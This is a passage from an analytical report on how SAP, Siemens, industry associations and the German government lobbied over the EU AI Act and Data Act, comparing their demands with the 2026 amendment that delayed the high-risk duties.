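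Bitkom surveyed companies about the Data Act. Among those that felt affected or were already implementing it, 66 percent reported high or very high effort. Three quarters said the work left them no time for innovation. The answers show that many companies find the law a burden, but they are opinions collected by an association that lobbies on the subject. In the same group, 90 percent wanted more advice from public bodies, and clearer guidance could meet that demand without a change in the law.

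Not all critics of the industry's demands defend the present text. The preface to the Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* says that simplification should mean more precise rules with clear responsibilities, not deregulation. Busch and the signatories of the pause letter could accept most of that. The two sides disagree about duties that are clear but still expensive to meet.

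The association of Germany's TÜV companies, which test and certify products, objects to moving AI rules into separate laws for each type of product. It argues that this would leave gaps, create a new patchwork and deprive Europe of the chance to set a worldwide standard for trustworthy AI, according to Heise's *Wake-up call from industry*. The TÜV companies have their own interest in this, because mandatory testing brings them business. But their warning about a patchwork is hard for the executives to dismiss, because the executives themselves complain about fragmented and overlapping rules.

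A delay also has a drawback that the "Stop the Clock" letter leaves out. If the EU had granted the full two years, a company could have sold a tool for ranking job applicants until August 2028 without first meeting the Act's requirements on training data and human oversight. An applicant who suspected the tool was unfair would have had to rely on existing discrimination and data protection laws, with less documentation to prove it.

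## What lawmakers changed, and how far it matches the demands

The European Commission rejected the two-year pause one day after the "Stop the Clock" letter appeared. In the Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025), spokesperson Thomas Regnier said there would be no pause and no grace period, because the dates were legal deadlines that Parliament and the Council had adopted. According to Reuters' *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* (2025), several EU countries, as well as companies, had pressed for a pause.

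Despite his refusal, Regnier left some room for change. He said the Commission took the concerns of industry and member states very seriously, and he pointed to a simplification package planned for later that year. A journalist told him that the technical standards for high-risk systems would not be ready until summer 2026, about when the duties were due to start. Regnier replied that he had no exact timeline.

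The duties for makers of general-purpose AI models began on schedule on 2 August 2025, so half of the pause campaign's request had failed within a month. The Commission had received the final code of practice for these companies only on 10 July, according to the law firm King & Spalding. Euronews' *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025) reported that in September a Commission director, Yvo Volman, told members of the European Parliament that an "overall moratorium" was not on the table. His wording did not rule out a partial delay.

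### From the proposal to the law

The Commission proposed such a delay on 19 November 2025 in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the AI part of the Digital Omnibus. The high-risk duties would be postponed by up to 16 months and start once the Commission had confirmed that the necessary standards and tools were available, according to SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI* (2026). Companies would have had the standards before the duties began, unless the 16 months ran out first, but they would not have known the start date in advance.

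Parliament preferred fixed dates. It adopted its position on 26 March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The Council had also agreed its position that month, and the two sides reached a deal on 7 May. Parliament approved the deal on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council followed on 29 June. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties for high-risk systems in the listed uses were originally due to start.

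| Duties | Original start | New start | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged | None |
| High-risk systems in the listed uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 4 months |

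The pause campaign had asked for a delay until August 2028 for the listed uses and got two thirds of it. The new dates are fixed, so companies could face the same problem if the standards are late again. The regulation only requires the Commission to have the supporting measures in place "in due time".

The 16-month delay may mean a longer exemption for products already on sale. If SAP starts selling a tool for ranking job applicants before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the tool after that date without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. If the tool is intended for public authorities, SAP must still comply by 2 August 2030. The AI Act already had such an exemption, but the amendment moves the cut-off date and clarifies that the exemption covers further copies of the same type and model. SAP may not benefit for long, because companies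 change cloud software often, though much depends on which updates count as significant.

### Simpler duties, a new ban and an exception for machinery

Most of the simplifications are modest. Companies now only have to take measures that support their staff's AI knowledge, rather than ensure that it is sufficient. That stricter duty had applied since February 2025, so the legal guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* is a little too generous when it concludes that lawmakers rolled back nothing already in force. Providers also have less to enter in the EU database when they judge that a system in a listed use isn't high-risk. Small and medium-sized companies may run a simpler quality management system, and somewhat larger ones, called small mid-caps, get other concessions, but SAP is far too big for either group.

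Lawmakers also added a ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without consent. It covers "nudification" apps built for the purpose, as well as general image generators if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has no adequate safeguards. Neither the pause letter nor the reports of the July 2025 interview mention anything like it.

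The hardest dispute concerned AI in industrial products. Parliament wanted lighter AI Act duties for products that have their own safety laws, including medical devices, radio equipment and toys. The member states refused, and Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026) described the Council in late April as heading for open conflict with Parliament. The compromise removes only machinery from the main part of the AI Act. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. For the other products, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where existing safety laws give equal protection, so that it can limit duplicate duties.

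Manufacturers such as Siemens gain more from this than SAP. Lawmakers also rewrote the definition of a safety component, which ZVEI had criticised. AI that only assists users or improves performance no longer counts as one, unless its failure would endanger health, safety or property. This may not fully settle ZVEI's complaint, because manufacturers still have to use the AI Act's test to decide whether a machine's AI is high-risk, and so may still have to work with two definitions.

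### The duties that reach SAP

The amendment did little to delay the rules for Joule, SAP's AI assistant, which answers questions and carries out tasks inside the company's programs. Dobler (2026) told SAP's customers in *Was gilt ab 2. August für Joule-Nutzer nach KI-Verordnung?* that the AI Act would reach Joule from 2 August 2026 and that they had duties of their own as deployers. SAP, as the provider, must make sure people know that they are dealing with AI. The extra four months apply only to the machine-readable marking of generated content and not, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS points out, to the other transparency duties, including those for systems that interact directly with people.

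These obligations are light. SAP's heavier ones, under the high-risk rules, cover products for sensitive uses such as hiring and now start in December 2027. The high-risk rules don't apply when a customer uses Joule to look up an invoice, but they could if SAP offered Joule for evaluating applicants.

Lawmakers also gave the EU's AI Office sole responsibility for most AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, made the underlying model. National authorities remain in charge of systems that SAP builds on models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

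The second change makes breaches of two existing AI Act duties punishable by fines. The first duty requires the provider of a high-risk system and its component suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The second requires the original provider to help a customer comply if that customer rebrands the system or alters it substantially. SAP could gain from the first, since its suppliers now have more reason to share information, but it could also be fined under the second. This change comes closest to SAP's registered request for a "sensible" division of responsibilities, but it leaves the main duties of model makers, providers and deployers unchanged, and SAP's entry doesn't mention fines.

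### The Data Act is still under negotiation

The European Commission put its changes to the Data Act in a separate proposal, also dated 19 November 2025. The proposal would merge four sets of data rules into one. The Frankfurt School's *Anhang zum Positionspapier* (2026) calls the merger sensible in principle because the present system is unclear. The Commission also plans model contract terms, standard clauses for cloud contracts and a helpdesk, which it says will help small and medium-sized companies in particular.

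In June 2026 Parliament was still working on this proposal, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. By then the Data Act had applied for nine months, so SAP had not obtained the suspension it asked for in February 2025. The proposal is broadly in line with SAP's later, milder request for "revision or clarifications", but almost any amendment would be.

### The German government's position

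Germany sent the Commission over ten pages of requests in October 2025, a month before the proposal, according to heise online's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules*. The government wanted to postpone both groups of high-risk duties by one year, which Digital Minister Karsten Wildberger had suggested months earlier. It also wanted to extend an exemption for very small companies to all small and medium-sized ones, and to align definitions in the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. It proposed deleting entire parts of the Data Act.

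Germany got the 12-month delay it wanted for regulated products and four months more than it wanted for the listed uses. It had less success with the fundamental rights impact assessment, which some deployers must carry out before they use a high-risk system. The federal government later confirmed that it wanted to delete this duty because it considered the assessment under data protection law sufficient, and said Parliament held essentially the same position. The recitals of the final regulation, which explain its changes, don't mention any such deletion.

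Chancellor Friedrich Merz went further in April 2026, when he said at the opening of the Hannover Messe, a large industrial fair, that he would try to free industrial AI from the AI Act's "too narrow corset", heise online's *Chancellor Merz* reported. The other member states did not follow him, and the exception for machinery is much narrower than what he asked for. His speech can't have prompted Parliament's position on industrial products, which Parliament had adopted more than three weeks earlier.

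### "Made for Germany"

The best-documented contact between the government and the two companies was through "Made for Germany", a business initiative whose members promise to invest in the country and discuss reforms with the government. Busch founded it with the heads of Deutsche Bank, the publisher Axel Springer and the consultancy FGS Global. They presented it to Merz and other ministers at the Chancellery on 21 July 2025, according to Deutsche Bank (2025), eight days after the Reuters report on Busch's interview with Klein. Il Sole 24 Ore lists SAP among the members.

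The initiative began with 61 companies and had 139 a year later. By then they had pledged more than €800 billion of investment through 2028, though Reuters noted it was unclear how much of this they had already planned. Pledges of that size still give members good reason to expect the government's attention.

On 20 April 2026, the day after his remarks on industrial AI, Merz spoke at an event of the initiative in Hanover. He addressed Busch by name and thanked the group for its suggestions and "intensive discussions". He also said he was open to changing data protection law and other rules if companies needed this to use their data (Merz, 2026, *Rede von Bundeskanzler Friedrich Merz*). The speech shows that Busch had access to the chancellor and that they shared some aims, but Merz mentioned neither SAP nor the AI Act, and SAP was one of well over 100 members of the initiative.

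### The German implementing act

Germany had until 2 August 2025 to name its AI authorities, but the draft law of December 2024 had not passed by then. The cabinet approved a new draft on 11 February 2026, and the government then brought it to the Bundestag. *Abstimmung über die Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Hausding, 2026) announced the debate for 11 June, and ntv's *Bundesnetzagentur wird zentrale Aufsichtsbehörde für Künstliche Intelligenz in Deutschland* (2026) reported on 12 June that the law had passed. It took effect on 29 July 2026, almost a year after the EU deadline.

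The German act makes the Bundesnetzagentur, which also regulates energy and telecommunications networks, the central authority for AI. According to Techkoll's *Tysk lag om AI-förordningen gäller från 29 juli, Bundesnetzagentur får central roll* (2026), the act covers the responsible authorities, measures to support innovation, and fines. The EU AI Act leaves these matters at least partly to the member states. On that description, the German act is close to the 1:1 implementation SAP requested, with no obvious extra duties for companies.

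SAP can't take much credit for that on the available evidence. Bitkom had also complained about the large number of authorities, and the TÜV-Verband, the association of testing companies, also welcomed the central authority in its paper *KI-MIG*. In March 2026 SAP's *AI Act Durchführungsgesetz* (2024) named three other German laws that the act would affect, including the whistleblower protection law, but proposed no wording for them.

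### Demands and outcomes

| Who asked | Demand | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pause campaign | Two more years for general-purpose AI models | Refused |
| Pause campaign | Two more years for high-risk systems in the listed uses | 16 months |
| Klein and Busch | A new legal framework | Refused; lawmakers amended the AI Act and kept its structure |
| Klein | Regulate outcomes, not the technology | Refused; checks before sale remain |
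| SAP | A "sensible" division of duties between model makers, providers and users | Main duties unchanged; new fines for failing to cooperate |
| SAP | Consistency with the GDPR and the Data Act | Partly met: more companies may use sensitive data to detect bias |
| SAP | 1:1 implementation of the AI Act in Germany | Largely met |
| SAP | Suspension, later "revision or clarifications", of the Data Act | Not suspended; amendments still in Parliament in June 2026 |
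| Siemens | End to mandatory transfers of product data | Undecided in June 2026 |
| German government | One more year for both groups of high-risk duties | 16 and 12 months |
| Merz | Free industrial AI from the AI Act where possible | Machinery only, with equivalent requirements to follow |

The companies had more success asking for extra time than asking for a different kind of law. Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, said the amendment extended deadlines "while preserving the AI Act's architecture". His colleague Arba Kokalari spoke of "pressing the pause button". Both descriptions are fair for the high-risk duties. Busch had objected to a delay that left the substance of the law in place, but except for machinery, that is largely what he got.

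### Whether SAP influenced the result

Klein and Busch can't have caused the Commission to plan the simplification package, because Regnier announced it on 4 July 2025, nine days before Reuters reported on the interview. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces the wider programme of ten omnibus packages to a call by EU leaders and says the first ones came in February 2025. The interview could still have affected what went into the AI proposal in November 2025.

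Many others were pushing for similar changes by then. Bitkom's *Ambitionierte Ausgestaltung des Digitalen Omnibuspakets auf EU-Ebene* (2025) includes a 40-page paper it sent out on 15 October, while SAP didn't register the omnibus as a project until the following February. The industry federation BDI called for later high-risk deadlines and better alignment with product laws in its *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The machinery association VDMA campaigned against double regulation, as PlasticPortal.eu's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy* shows. The US administration also opposed Europe's approach, and Vice President JD Vance had warned at the Paris summit in February 2025 against excessive AI regulation.

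The German AI association, KI Bundesverband, claimed success on the day of the proposal. In *Digital Omnibus stärkt europäische KI-Unternehmen* (2025), one of its board members said the proposal contained many of the changes the association had called for in its studies. The association may be right about the overlap, but it has an interest in showing its members results. Several lobbies asked for the same delay and could all claim the same success, but at most some of them made a difference.

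Critics of the amendment said Europe was caving in to Big Tech, according to Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026). That term usually refers to the largest American companies, so if the critics are right, SAP may have benefited from other companies' lobbying.

The regulation attributes the delay to late standards and to member states that were slow to set up their authorities, which raised the cost of complying. Germany was one of those states, so its own lateness helped justify the delay it had requested. The recitals also refer to "consultations of stakeholders", so companies' complaints clearly played some part. But the standards were late, and lawmakers would have had a strong reason to move the dates even if SAP had not lobbied.

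SAP's entry contains no request on AI that is specific enough to compare with the law, which limits the evidence of SAP's influence. The German government, by contrast, asked for Article 63(1) of the AI Act to cover all small and medium-sized companies, and the final law extends that article's simpler quality management rules to them. Even this match doesn't prove that Germany caused the change, since others may have asked for it too.

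A letter from SAP to the Commission or a ministry could fill that gap, and people can request such documents under EU and German freedom of information rules. The most convincing evidence would be a draft without a certain passage, followed by a letter or meeting minutes in which SAP proposed it, and then a draft that contained it. An official's note explaining the change would help even more, particularly if no other lobbyist had made the same proposal. SAP's filings, Klein's public statements and the regulation's recitals contain no such evidence.

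Executives can also have influence without writing to anyone, because other lobbyists quote them. The Lobbyregister contains a message to someone who had asked for "concrete input" on the EU's simplification plans. The sender argues that the AI Act is holding back growth and cites Busch's public warnings as evidence that German industry wants radical reform. Here, a lobbyist used an executive's public criticism in private lobbying on the omnibus, but Busch was the head of Siemens, not SAP.
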